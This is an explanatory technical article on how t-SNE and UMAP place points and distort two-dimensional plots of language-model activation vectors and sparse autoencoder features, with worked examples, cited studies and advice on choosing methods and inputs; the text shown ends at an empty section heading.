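# Distortions of t-SNE and UMAP when visualizing neural representations

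## Neural representations and the claims their pictures are used for

t-SNE and UMAP are algorithms for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat page. Each takes a set of vectors, which are lists of numbers that may run to thousands of entries, and gives every vector a position in two dimensions, so that similar vectors tend to land close together. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) in 2008. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) followed in 2018, from Leland McInnes and colleagues. Biologists use both to sort cells by gene activity. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, use them to look at the vectors that a network computes.

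Two dimensions cannot hold everything that thousands can, so these plots distort. They can show clusters where the data have none, cut a continuous curve into pieces, and misstate how far apart two groups lie. How much this matters depends on what somebody wants to conclude from the plot. Two terms help to keep the data and the picture apart. The original space is the high-dimensional space of the vectors before any reduction, and the embedding is the set of two-dimensional positions on the page. (Machine-learning writers also call a model's own vectors "embeddings". Below, the word means only the positions on the page.)

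### Activation vectors and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector. The vector depends on the preceding text as well as the token, so "bank" has different vectors after a sentence about rivers and after one about loans.

The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, uses vectors of 768 numbers (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). Current models use several thousand. The seven models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of interpretability tools from Alibaba's Qwen team, range from 2,048 to 5,120, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 4,096 for the smaller of its two models and 7,168 for the larger. Most commercial providers do not publish such details about their closed models, according to *Black-Box Inference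 of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A thousand tokens passing through the 43 layers of the smaller DeepSeek model produce 43,000 vectors, or about 176 million numbers.

A single entry of these vectors rarely has a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one entry, or neuron, that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's explanation is superposition, the idea that a network may represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. A combination of neurons is a direction in the space of activation vectors. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction, and the activation vector extends further in that direction when the property is more strongly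 present.

Some features seem to need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to each input in some subset of inputs. A two-number feature counts as two-dimensional only if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could fail this test because they are independent, and dog breeds could fail it because they never occur together. The days of the week, which are arranged in a circle, come much closer to passing.

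### Sparse autoencoders and their decoder directions

Nobody hands the researcher a list of features, so the researcher has to extract one. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues write the decomposition as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant offset, dᵢ is the decoder's direction for feature i, with length one, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active on this input. An encoder computes the fᵢ by subtracting an offset from x, multiplying by a matrix, adding a second offset and setting negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each dᵢ by fᵢ(x) and adds up the results and b. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of x and penalizes feature activity.

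For example, suppose the vectors have two entries and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3.6, 4.8) can be written as 3.6 times the first direction plus 4.8 times the second, for a total activity of 8.4, or as 6 times the third direction, for a total of 6. The penalty favors using the third direction alone because its total is lower. The Qwen team instead enforces sparsity by keeping the 50 or 100 largest activities for each vector and setting the rest to zero.

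Dictionaries are much larger than the vectors they explain. Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, and the Qwen dictionaries have roughly 32,000 to 128,000. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) offers sparse autoencoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 among them. Anyone can now download a hundred thousand decoder directions, and a scatter plot is the obvious way to get an overview of them. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether features are actual parts of the model or only a convenient description of it.

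### What a dot can stand for

Three quite different objects end up in these plots, and they can look alike on the page.

In a plot of token activations, each dot is one token in one context at one layer, so the plot depends heavily on the text the researcher fed in. A plot of decoder directions has one dot for each dictionary entry and uses no input text. Bricken and colleagues made a plot of this second kind with UMAP, combining the 4,096 features of one dictionary with the 512 of a smaller one. Adjacent dots in their plot suggest that two features have similar directions, but features with similar directions aren't necessarily active on the same sentences.

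A cluster of decoder directions may also be a single feature split into many pieces. Engels and colleagues argue that if the model represents something as a circle, the sparsity penalty pushes the autoencoder to cover that circle with many similar directions, each handling a short stretch of it. They used this idea to make the remaining kind of plot, in which each dot is an activation vector rebuilt from a few features. They grouped decoder directions by similarity and reconstructed the activation vectors from only the features in one group, leaving out tokens on which none of those features was active. A shape in the resulting plot belongs to that one component of the vectors. It can be invisible in a plot of the full vectors, where everything else the model represents about the token also affects the distances.

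### PCA

Engels and colleagues made the final plot with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A PCA plot keeps two of these directions, called components, usually the first two, and drops the rest.

A PCA plot is a projection of the data, so two points are at least as far apart in the original space as they are in the plot. Two points that overlap in the plot may still differ greatly along a component it leaves out. The share of variance in the plotted components measures how much is missing. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) plotted about 486,000 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a language model as a vector of 768 numbers. The first two components held 6.6%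 of the variance, and the PCA plot was a blur. People use t-SNE and UMAP because they can show structure that such a plot misses. On the same vectors, both methods produced clusters that matched topics such as mathematics and video games.

### Distance in thousands of dimensions

t-SNE and UMAP work from each point's nearest neighbors in the original space, so everything depends on what "near" means there. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line kind: square the difference in each entry, add up, take the root. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares direction only, with 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Cosine distance is one minus that.

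Euclidean and cosine distance can disagree about which vectors are nearest neighbors. For example, (1, 0) is closer to (0, 1) than to (3, 0) by Euclidean distance, at 1.41 versus 2, but its cosine distance to (3, 0) is zero, which makes (3, 0) the nearest. Scaling all vectors to length one makes both distances rank neighbors identically, because the squared Euclidean distance then equals twice the cosine distance. de Bodt and colleagues scaled their Wikipedia vectors for this reason. Raw activations can also contain vectors of extreme length, often at the first token of a sequence, which are far from everything else by Euclidean distance. The Qwen team filtered these out before training its autoencoders.

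In high dimensions, distances between random vectors become nearly equal relative to their size, which statisticians call concentration of distances. Suppose every entry of two vectors is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared difference in one entry averages 2, so over d entries the squared distance averages 2d and the distance is about √(2d). The random deviations largely cancel in the sum, and the typical spread of the distance stays near 1 however large d grows. For d = 300, the formula gives 24.5. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, drew 10,000 such distances in 300 dimensions and found most of them near 25 and none below 20. For d = 4,096, the typical distance would be about 90.

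*Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025) derives the same result for the nearest and farthest neighbors. As the dimension grows, the gap between their distances approaches a constant that depends on the number of points but not on the dimension, so the gap shrinks towards zero relative to the distances. Cosine similarity has the same problem, according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026). For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, it typically differs from zero by only about 0.016. Data in which all pairwise distances are almost the same are called near-equidistant.

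Distances between activation vectors are less concentrated than distances between random vectors. Nielsen and colleagues ran 50,000 short text snippets from each of three collections through five language models and compared the final vectors. In the model Pythia, on snippets from books, every distance exceeded 15 and only two fell below 20, but the distances spread more widely than in the random case. The vectors that the models store for vocabulary items showed no concentration at all in three of the five models. The degree to which a given set of vectors is equidistant therefore has to be measured. *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that almost all pairs in high dimensions are a similar mid-to-far distance apart, and only a small fraction are close.

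Where distances do concentrate, a little noise can change which point is nearest. Some points also become hubs, which are among the nearest neighbors of many other points. Nielsen and colleagues counted a point as a hub if it was among the 10 nearest neighbors of at least 100 points. In text data, they found hubs next to snippets with no similarity in meaning. A plot could therefore preserve every original neighbor and still place unrelated texts side by side.

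### Three scores

Three numbers recur in arguments over these plots.

The silhouette score measures how well groups separate. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. If one group lies at 0 and 1 on a line and another at 5 and 7, then for the point at 0, a is 1 and b is 6, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. The other three points score 0.80, 0.56 and 0.69, and the average is 0.72. The score can differ enormously depending on whether distances are measured in the original space or in the plot, so a reported score should specify which was used. When points are nearly equidistant, the score is low even for real groups. For example, a = 88 and b = 90 give a score of 0.02, although a difference of 2 is about twice the spread that chance produces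 in the distance between two random points.

Neighbor recall is the fraction of a point's nearest neighbors in the original space that are also among its nearest neighbors in the plot. If a point's five nearest neighbors are A, B, C, D and E in the original space and A, C, F, G and H in the plot, its recall is 2/5, or 0.4. The plot's recall is the average over all points. A random arrangement of n points has an expected recall of k/(n − 1) for k neighbors, which is 0.01 for 10 neighbors among 1,001 points. On the Wikipedia vectors, de Bodt and colleagues measured a recall of 0.26 for t-SNE, 0.08 for UMAP and 0.00 for PCA, with 10 neighbors. UMAP's recall is thousands of times better than chance for a dataset of that size, but on average about nine of a paragraph's ten true neighbors are not among its ten nearest points in the plot.

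Neighbor accuracy is the fraction of labeled points whose class is correctly predicted by a vote among their nearest neighbors. If three of a Monday token's five nearest neighbors are Monday tokens and two are Friday tokens, the vote is correct. If the vote is correct for 8 of 10 points, the accuracy is 0.8. Accuracy can be perfect while recall is zero if the plot replaces all of each point's neighbors with other members of the same class.

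### Five claims

People use two-dimensional plots of neural representations to support at least five claims. The next two sections explain how t-SNE and UMAP place points and what choices go into a plot. The sections after those cover the claims one by one.

1. These points are neighbors: dots that touch on the page are also close in the original space.
2. There are separate groups: the white space between two islands of dots corresponds to a gap in the data.
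3. This group is nearer to that one, or more spread out than that one.
4. These points form a continuous curve, ring or sheet.
5. The model uses this shape in its computation.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. High neighbor recall supports the first but leaves the third open, because a plot can preserve every neighborhood and still arrange the neighborhoods in any order. No plot or score can establish the fifth, because it concerns what the network does with the vectors. Testing it requires changing the activations along the supposed shape and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Engels and colleagues did this for the circles of weekdays and months in two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using calendar arithmetic questions, and concluded that the models do compute with these circles. They also cite Hanna and colleagues, who found a U-shape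 in a model's representation of the numbers from 0 to 100 but then found that it played no causal role.

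## How t-SNE and UMAP place points

The most direct way to draw high-dimensional data is to make every distance on the page match the distance in the original space, which an older method, metric multidimensional scaling, tries to do. On de Bodt and colleagues' Wikipedia vectors, it produced a fuzzy cloud, because the original distances were all similar and no flat arrangement can reproduce that.

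t-SNE and UMAP keep only the near neighbors, and each works in two stages. The first turns the original distances into affinities, numbers from 0 to 1 that say how strongly two points count as neighbors. The second moves dots around the page until the affinities computed from their positions come as close as possible to the original ones.

### t-SNE's affinities

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, center a bell-shaped Gaussian curve on each point i. The affinity of i for another point j is the height of the curve at j's distance, divided by the sum of the heights at all other points:

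p(j|i) = exp(−D(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−D(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

Here D(i,j) is the distance in the original space, σᵢ is the width of the curve around i, and k runs over every point except i. Each point's affinities sum to 1.

If a point's only neighbors lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 and the width is 1, the curve's heights at those distances are 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01. Dividing each height by their sum, about 0.75, gives affinities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. With a width of 3, the curve is flatter, and the affinities become 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26.

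The user does not choose the widths. The user chooses one number, the perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the width at each point that produces it. The definition is

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) · log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy of the affinities in bits. If a point has equal affinity for k neighbors and none for the rest, its perplexity is exactly k, so van der Maaten and Hinton interpret perplexity as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbors. In the example, a width of 1 gives H = 0.79 and a perplexity of about 1.72, and a width of 3 gives a perplexity of 2.95. A wider curve always gives a higher perplexity, and *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that only one width gives each perplexity. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range. Most implementations default to 30, according to *Attraction-Repulsion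 Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020), and modern ones compute each point's affinities only for its nearest neighbors, whose number is three times the perplexity. At the default, each point therefore has zero affinity for all but its 90 nearest neighbors.

If all three distances were ten times as large, a width of 1 would give the neighbor at distance 10 almost all of the affinity, and the perplexity would drop to 1. The search therefore widens the curve to a width of 10, which brings the perplexity back to 1.72 and the affinities back to 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. So t-SNE computes the same affinities for a tight group and for a copy of it ten times as spread out.

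Affinities can be lopsided. An isolated point gives its nearest neighbor a high affinity, while that neighbor, sitting in a dense group, gives the isolated point almost none. t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by the number of points n:

p(i,j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

These values sum to 1 over all ordered pairs. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this form to handle outliers. With a single Gaussian width for the whole dataset, an outlier would have tiny affinities for every other point, so its dot could land anywhere with almost no effect on the loss. With the averaged form, each point's affinities sum to more than 1/(2n), so the loss constrains where every dot goes relative to the others.

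### t-SNE's arrangement on the page

A separate rule turns distances on the page into affinities. SNE, the earlier method that van der Maaten and Hinton started from, used a Gaussian curve, which is the natural choice but suffers from what they call the crowding problem. Suppose points fill a ten-dimensional region evenly. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so if ten points lie within distance 1 of some point, about 10,230 lie between distances 1 and 2. On the page, the ring between radius 1 and radius 2 has only three times the area of the disc inside it. The moderately distant points don't fit there, so they end up too far out, and each exerts a small pull toward the middle. Together, these many pulls crush the dots into the center and close the gaps between groups.

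t-SNE instead uses a curve with a heavy tail, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the method its "t":

w(i,j) = 1 / (1 + d(i,j)²)  and  q(i,j) = w(i,j) / Z

d(i,j) is the distance on the page and Z is the sum of w over all pairs. A similarity of 0.01 corresponds to a page distance of 2.1 under SNE's Gaussian, exp(−d²), and about 10 under the heavy-tailed curve. Moderate distances in the data therefore turn into much longer ones on the page. This makes room for the crowd, and it also means that some of the white space in a t-SNE plot comes from the curve.

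The algorithm then looks for positions that minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

C = Σ p(i,j) · log( p(i,j) / q(i,j) )

This measure penalizes separating true neighbors more heavily than placing unrelated points side by side. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.0001, which are true neighbors that the plot has separated, adds 0.01 × ln 100 ≈ 0.046 to the sum. A pair with p = 0 adds nothing, however close together its dots are. Placing such a pair close together is penalized only indirectly, because its large w increases Z and so lowers every other pair's q.

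The gradient of C gives the direction in which to move each dot. With yᵢ as the position of dot i, it is

4 · Σⱼ (p(i,j) − q(i,j)) · (yᵢ − yⱼ) · w(i,j)

Each step moves the dot against this gradient, which pulls a pair together if p exceeds q, because the dots are too far apart on the page, and pushes it apart if q exceeds p. Van der Maaten and Hinton compare this to springs between the dots. Their procedure starts with the dots scattered at random in a tiny cloud and takes 1,000 steps, adding to each step a fraction of the previous one so that the dots build up momentum.

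The cost has many local minima, so different random starts can lead to different plots. Early exaggeration helps to avoid the bad minima. During the first steps, the algorithm multiplies every p by a constant while the q's still sum to 1. The q's are then all too small to match the p's, and the algorithm lowers the cost most by making the q's of the closest neighbors large. Groups contract into tight clumps with empty space between them, so the clumps can move past one another into a good overall arrangement before the algorithm removes the factor. The original paper used a factor of 4 for 50 steps. Böhm and colleagues give 12 for 250 steps as the modern default.

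### UMAP's neighbor graph

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive UMAP from Riemannian geometry and algebraic topology. They assume that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface, and where the points look uneven, they change the local unit of distance until the assumption holds. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) illustrates this without topology. Copies of the data are printed on stretchy paper, one per point, with a different point highlighted on each. The circle that holds the highlighted point's k nearest neighbors is cut out of each copy. The circles are then stretched to the same size and stacked so that the points line up.

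In formulas, the affinity of point i for one of its k nearest neighbors j is

v(j|i) = exp( −(D(i,j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ )

and its affinity for every other point is zero. k is the n_neighbors setting, 15 by default. ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbor. Because the formula subtracts it, the nearest neighbor always has an affinity of exactly 1, no matter how far away it is. The algorithm then searches for the width σᵢ at which the k affinities sum to log₂ k, a target that McInnes and colleagues settled on by experiment. For 15 neighbors, the sum is 3.9.

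UMAP chooses a width for each point so that the point's affinities to its k nearest neighbors sum to log₂ k. For three neighbors at distances 1, 2 and 3, the sum must be log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. The nearest neighbor gets an affinity of 1, which leaves 0.58 for the other two. A width of 1.13 gives them 0.41 and 0.17. Multiplying the distances by ten multiplies the width by ten and does not change the affinities, as in t-SNE.

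To combine the two directions, UMAP takes a "fuzzy union":

v(i,j) = v(j|i) + v(i|j) − v(j|i) · v(i|j)

UMAP combines the two affinities as if they were independent probabilities that a link exists, giving the probability that at least one of the links does. Affinities of 0.41 and 0.17 combine to 0.51. Affinities of 1 and 0 combine to 1, whereas t-SNE's averaging would halve the link. An outlier's link to its nearest neighbor therefore stays at full strength in UMAP even if k other points are closer to that neighbor.

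### UMAP's arrangement on the page

On the page, UMAP uses a curve of the same family as t-SNE's:

w(i,j) = 1 / (1 + a · d(i,j)^(2b))

With a = b = 1, this is t-SNE's curve. The user controls a and b through min_dist, the smallest distance the plot should aim for between neighboring dots. The algorithm fits a and b to a target curve that equals 1 up to min_dist and decays exponentially beyond it, so there's little to gain from moving neighbors closer than min_dist. McInnes and colleagues regard min_dist as an essentially aesthetic parameter. Their paper gives default values of a ≈ 1.93 and b ≈ 0.79, and Böhm and colleagues, who ran a later version, give 1.6 and 0.9.

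UMAP's stated objective is the cross-entropy between the two sets of affinities:

Σ v · log(v / w) + (1 − v) · log( (1 − v) / (1 − w) )

The sum runs over all pairs of points and treats each pair as a yes-or-no question about whether the two are neighbors. The first part penalizes neighbors that are far apart on the page, and the second penalizes non-neighbors that are close together. UMAP does not divide by a total like t-SNE's Z, so each pair contributes separately.

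A dataset of 70,000 points has about 2.4 billion pairs, nearly all of them non-neighbors, so UMAP samples the repulsion between points instead of computing it for every pair. It starts from a layout derived from the neighbor graph. In each pass over the data, it selects each link with probability v, the link's weight in the graph, and pulls its two ends together. For each pull, it also draws a few random points, five by default, and pushes one end of the link away from them, a method called negative sampling. The step size shrinks to zero over the run.

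### The objective UMAP really optimizes

McInnes and colleagues intended negative sampling as a cheap approximation of the cross-entropy. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what the procedure minimizes on average and obtained a different function. (Strictly, the updates as implemented match no function at all. Pushing both members of each random pair fixes this and leaves the plots qualitatively the same.)

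Let Sᵢ be the sum of point i's affinities, which is usually close to log₂ k, and let m be the number of random points per pull. In the stated objective, the repulsion between i and j has weight 1 − v(i,j), which is 1 for almost every pair. In the effective objective, its weight is

(Sᵢ + Sⱼ) · m / 2n

Repulsion is weaker than stated because each point takes part in only a handful of pulls per pass, each pull brings m pushes, and those pushes are spread over n possible partners. With 15 neighbors, m = 5 and 70,000 points, the repulsion weight is about 0.00028, some 3,600 times smaller than the stated value, while attraction keeps its full weight.

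When repulsion has weight r, the ideal page affinity for a pair with input affinity v is v / (v + r) rather than v. Input affinities of 1, 0.41 and 0.17 become targets of 0.9997, 0.9993 and 0.998, while the target for non-neighbors is 0. The targets therefore record little more than which points are neighbors, and almost nothing about how close those neighbors are.

Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on gene-activity data from cells of the worm C. elegans. They inverted the affinities, so that the farthest of each cell's neighbors counted the most and the nearest the least. The plot looked much the same, and they judged it slightly better, if anything.

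In another test, UMAP was given 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring, which required no reduction, and started from the correct layout. After 10,000 passes, the band of the ring had shrunk nearly to a line, because the effective objective pulls every pair of neighbors toward a page affinity of almost 1. Minimizing the stated objective would instead have pushed the points apart. Under that objective, UMAP's final plot has a loss of about 70,200, while a layout with all points infinitely far from one another has a loss of only 63,000.

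The weight r also falls in proportion to 1/n. Böhm and colleagues confirmed this on subsets of MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 activation vectors with the same UMAP settings therefore also changes the balance of forces tenfold.

### Attraction and repulsion

With all of this in hand, the two methods turn out to be close relatives. Böhm and colleagues wrote both gradients in one notation, using t-SNE's curve on the page for both:

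t-SNE: Σⱼ v·w·(yᵢ − yⱼ) − (n/Z) · Σⱼ w²·(yᵢ − yⱼ)

UMAP: Σⱼ v·w·(yᵢ − yⱼ) − Σⱼ w/(d² + ε)·(yᵢ − yⱼ)

Here v stands for each method's own input affinities before any division by n, and ε = 0.001 prevents division by zero. The first sum is attraction between neighbors and is the same in both lines. The second is repulsion between all points. If ε were 1, the two repulsion sums would differ only by the factor n/Z. Setting ε to 1 hardly altered the UMAP plots.

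Böhm and colleagues then removed the other differences between t-SNE and UMAP by replacing both methods' affinities with binary values that record whether either point is among the other's 15 nearest neighbors. The t-SNE plots were almost identical to the default ones, and the UMAP plots changed little. The remaining difference between the methods is the strength of attraction relative to repulsion.

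They varied that strength in t-SNE by keeping the exaggeration factor on for the whole run. On MNIST, ordinary t-SNE filled the plot with ten clusters and little white space between them. With a factor of 4, the clusters shrank, the white space grew greatly, and the plot looked like UMAP's. With a factor of 30, the clusters joined up. Exaggerated t-SNE also matched UMAP on their other datasets, though the best factor varied somewhat. Neighbor recall, measured with 15 neighbors, fell from 0.34 with no exaggeration to 0.12 at a factor of 4 and 0.06 at 30.

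All these plots used the same affinities, so the white gaps between clusters can vary greatly in width for the same data. UMAP's clusters are compact because it samples the repulsion instead of computing it in full. When Böhm and colleagues computed the full repulsion, it dominated the layout, and they recovered the usual UMAP picture only after multiplying the repulsion by 0.0001.

Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022) explain the same effect through Z in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*. t-SNE computes Z from the plot and typically ends with a value between 50 and 100 times the number of points, or 3.5 to 7 million for MNIST. Negative sampling works as if Z were fixed at the number of pairs divided by m, which is 490 million for MNIST. To match this larger constant, the affinities in the plot have to rise, which requires neighbors to move much closer together. Varying the constant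 produced a continuous series of plots that included t-SNE's and UMAP's.

Both forces weaken with distance in the plot. In t-SNE, the pull between two neighbors is proportional to d/(1 + d²), which is 0.5 at distance 1, 0.1 at distance 10 and 0.01 at distance 100. The push weakens faster, roughly as 1/d³ at long range, so neighbors that were separated early still attract each other on balance. But this attraction is weak and other points are in the way, so part of a group can get stuck far from the rest. This is one reason the starting positions matter so much.

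### A different ruler for every point

t-SNE and UMAP adjust the unit of distance to each point's surroundings in the original space, but in the plot they use the same curve for every point to convert distance to similarity. This mismatch is easiest to see with an isolated point, such as one whose three nearest neighbors are at distances 88, 89 and 90. Random vectors with 4,096 entries are also about this far apart. The t-SNE column uses a perplexity of 1.72 throughout.

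| Distances to the three neighbors | t-SNE width | t-SNE affinities | UMAP width | UMAP affinities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 | 1.13 | 1, 0.41, 0.17 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 | 11.3 | 1, 0.41, 0.17 |
| 88, 89, 90 | 7.2 | 0.82, 0.15, 0.03 | 1.13 | 1, 0.41, 0.17 |

The last row has nearly the same affinities as the first, although its neighbors are all about equally far away. In general, adding a constant to the distances has this effect, which influences how clusters appear. t-SNE has to reach the perplexity and UMAP has to reach log₂ k, so every point receives neighbors, even if nothing is near it. Because each method uses the same curve for every point on the page, it places an isolated point as close to its assigned neighbors as it would place a point in the middle of a dense group. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot draw an extreme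 outlier, one dot very far from all the others, whatever the input.

t-SNE would distort even two-dimensional data. Van der Maaten and Hinton note in a footnote that a dataset is no longer a perfect model of itself, because the width of the Gaussian around each point varies in the original space but not on the page.

### What neither objective contains

Suppose a dataset consists of two groups of 1,000 activation vectors, so far apart that each vector's 90 nearest neighbors are all in its own group.

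When no point in one group has a neighbor in the other, moving the groups from 100 units apart to 10,000 changes no affinities in t-SNE or UMAP, because every affinity between the groups was already zero. The repulsion between the groups doesn't depend on their original distance either, since it is calculated only from positions in the plot. With no attraction between the groups, both objectives improve slightly whenever the groups drift farther apart, and the drift has no natural end. The width of the gap therefore depends on the starting positions, the balance of forces and when the optimization stops. If a few points have neighbors in both groups, their links hold the groups closer together, but this closeness reflects the number of links rather than the original distance.

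If one group's spread grows tenfold but all neighbors remain within the group, the kernel widths adapt and the affinities stay the same, so the plot doesn't show which group was more spread out. The number of points does affect a group's size in the plot, but only indirectly. Every dot repels all the others and is attracted only to its own neighbors, so a group with more points takes up more room. A big island therefore usually means many points, and it can come from a very compact group.

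The rescaling also removes differences in density. A point's k nearest neighbors are close in a dense region and far away in a sparse one, but after the rescaling both regions have the same affinities. Topos Institute quotes a warning from McInnes and colleagues that UMAP would try to put a very loose structure in one area and a very dense one in another "on an even footing". Damrich and Hamprecht cite work by Narayan, Berger and Cho, which found that UMAP spreads out dense regions and contracts sparse ones compared with the data.

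## Choosing the method, the vectors and the settings

Making a plot requires choosing a method, the input vectors, a distance measure, a neighborhood size and the points' starting positions. Any one of these choices can change the plot enough to change what a reader concludes.

### Matching the method to the question

de Bodt and colleagues, whose review grew out of a 2024 seminar that included UMAP's Leland McInnes, list typical uses for the common methods. In simplified form, their advice looks like this:

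| Question | Method | What it tries to keep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are these groups? | PCA | Variance, through a flat projection | Hides everything along later components |
| How far apart are these groups? | Metric multidimensional scaling | All pairwise distances | Gives a blur when the distances are all similar |
| Do the points form a continuous shape? | Isomap | Distances along a graph of neighbors | One false link can create a shortcut |
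| Do the points form a continuous shape? | PHATE | Distances based on random walks along that graph | Hard to read if the data have no such shape |
| Which points are neighbors, and do they form groups? | t-SNE, UMAP | Nearest neighbors | Distances between groups mean little |

Isomap links each point to its nearest neighbors and measures the distance between two points as the length of the shortest path along the links. It then looks for a flat arrangement with the same distances. On a ring of radius 1, opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line but about 3.14 apart along the ring, and Isomap uses the longer distance. A single false link across the ring would shorten many paths. PHATE compares where random walks along the links tend to go from each point, so one false link distorts the result less.

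In the review's examples, the choice of method changed which structure was visible. One dataset contains 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue aged 0 to 120 days, which should form a progression. PHATE showed one, while UMAP and especially t-SNE showed separate clusters. On 23,800 cells from mouse cortex, PCA and multidimensional scaling separated the three major classes of cell. t-SNE and UMAP showed about a dozen families, but not which ones belonged to the same class. Across the four datasets, t-SNE preserved the most nearest neighbors, and PCA and multidimensional scaling best preserved pairwise distances.

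Methods suited to distances may reveal little structure in language-model vectors. In both sets of cells, the first two principal components held about 49% of the variance, after preprocessing had already cut the data to 50 components. They held only 6.6% for the Wikipedia paragraphs and 5.8% for a set of human genotypes, which multidimensional scaling turned into a disc with weakly separated groups. Checking this percentage first therefore helps in choosing a method. If it is only a few percent, computing the distances between groups in the original space is more useful than trying to show them in two dimensions.

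A single project can need more than one method. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) examined activation vectors from GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMa-7B. The researchers used PCA to see whether the vectors trace a shape as the position in the text advances, on the grounds that UMAP does not meaningfully preserve geometric shapes. They plotted all 15 pairs of the first six principal components, and GPT-2's positions formed a clear winding pattern in every pair. They used both PCA and UMAP to see whether two kinds of network component write to different regions of the space.

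Earlier surveys concentrated on picking a technique, and they recommend t-SNE or UMAP for studying neighborhoods. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers on how analyses based on such plots go wrong. It adds that the right technique can still mislead because of poor settings or because its results vary between runs.

### Selecting the vectors

The first decision about vectors is whether to keep the one for each text's first token. The ICLR Blogposts article found that in both GPT-2 and LLaMa, vectors at the first position were far longer than all the others. The special start marker at the beginning of LLaMa's texts isn't the cause, since most ordinary tokens also produced very long vectors when placed first. The effect appears after the first few layers, is strongest in the middle of the network and fades in the last layers.

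A few such vectors can dominate a PCA plot, because PCA works with squared lengths. Suppose a text has 1,024 tokens, and the first token's vector has length 100 while the rest have length 5. The first token then accounts for 28% of the total squared length. Vector length also rises gradually through the layers of both models and jumps in the last block, so a plot that mixes layers may mostly show which layer each vector came from. The researchers dropped the first token from most plots and scaled the vectors to length one in several.

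Averaging the vectors is another choice that's easy to miss. The researchers averaged theirs over texts to reduce clutter in their PCA plots of network components. Averaging over 64 texts, the number in their LLaMa data, shrinks independent random variation eightfold, so the averages for two components can be clearly separate even if the individual vectors overlap. For their UMAP plots, they used individual vectors, fitting UMAP to a random 100,000 and plotting a different 500,000.

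Selecting inputs by activation strength can by itself create a gap in a plot. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) looked for curved shapes in the activations of a small Qwen model, using an autoencoder whose features are quadratic functions of the activation vector. For each group of interacting features, they found the most relevant three-dimensional subspace and projected inputs onto it. They plotted only the 64,000 of 256,000 inputs with the strongest activations, and warn in a caption that leaving out the long tail of weak activations produces an "illusory gap".

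Plotting only the strongest activations can create clusters that the full data lack. Suppose the data spread evenly along a line from −4 to 4 and activation strength is the distance from zero. The strongest quarter of the points lies between −4 and −3 and between 3 and 4, so a plot of that quarter shows two groups separated by an empty stretch six units long. The projection is linear, so the selection alone causes the gap. t-SNE or UMAP would also show two separate groups on the same subset, and no setting could restore the missing points.

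Engels and colleagues made a milder selection for their plots of weekdays and months, because the reconstructions of the tokens they left out would have landed on a single spot. The safest way to check whether a gap comes from the selection is to add a random sample of the omitted inputs in gray and see whether they fill it.

### Points in the middle and points far away

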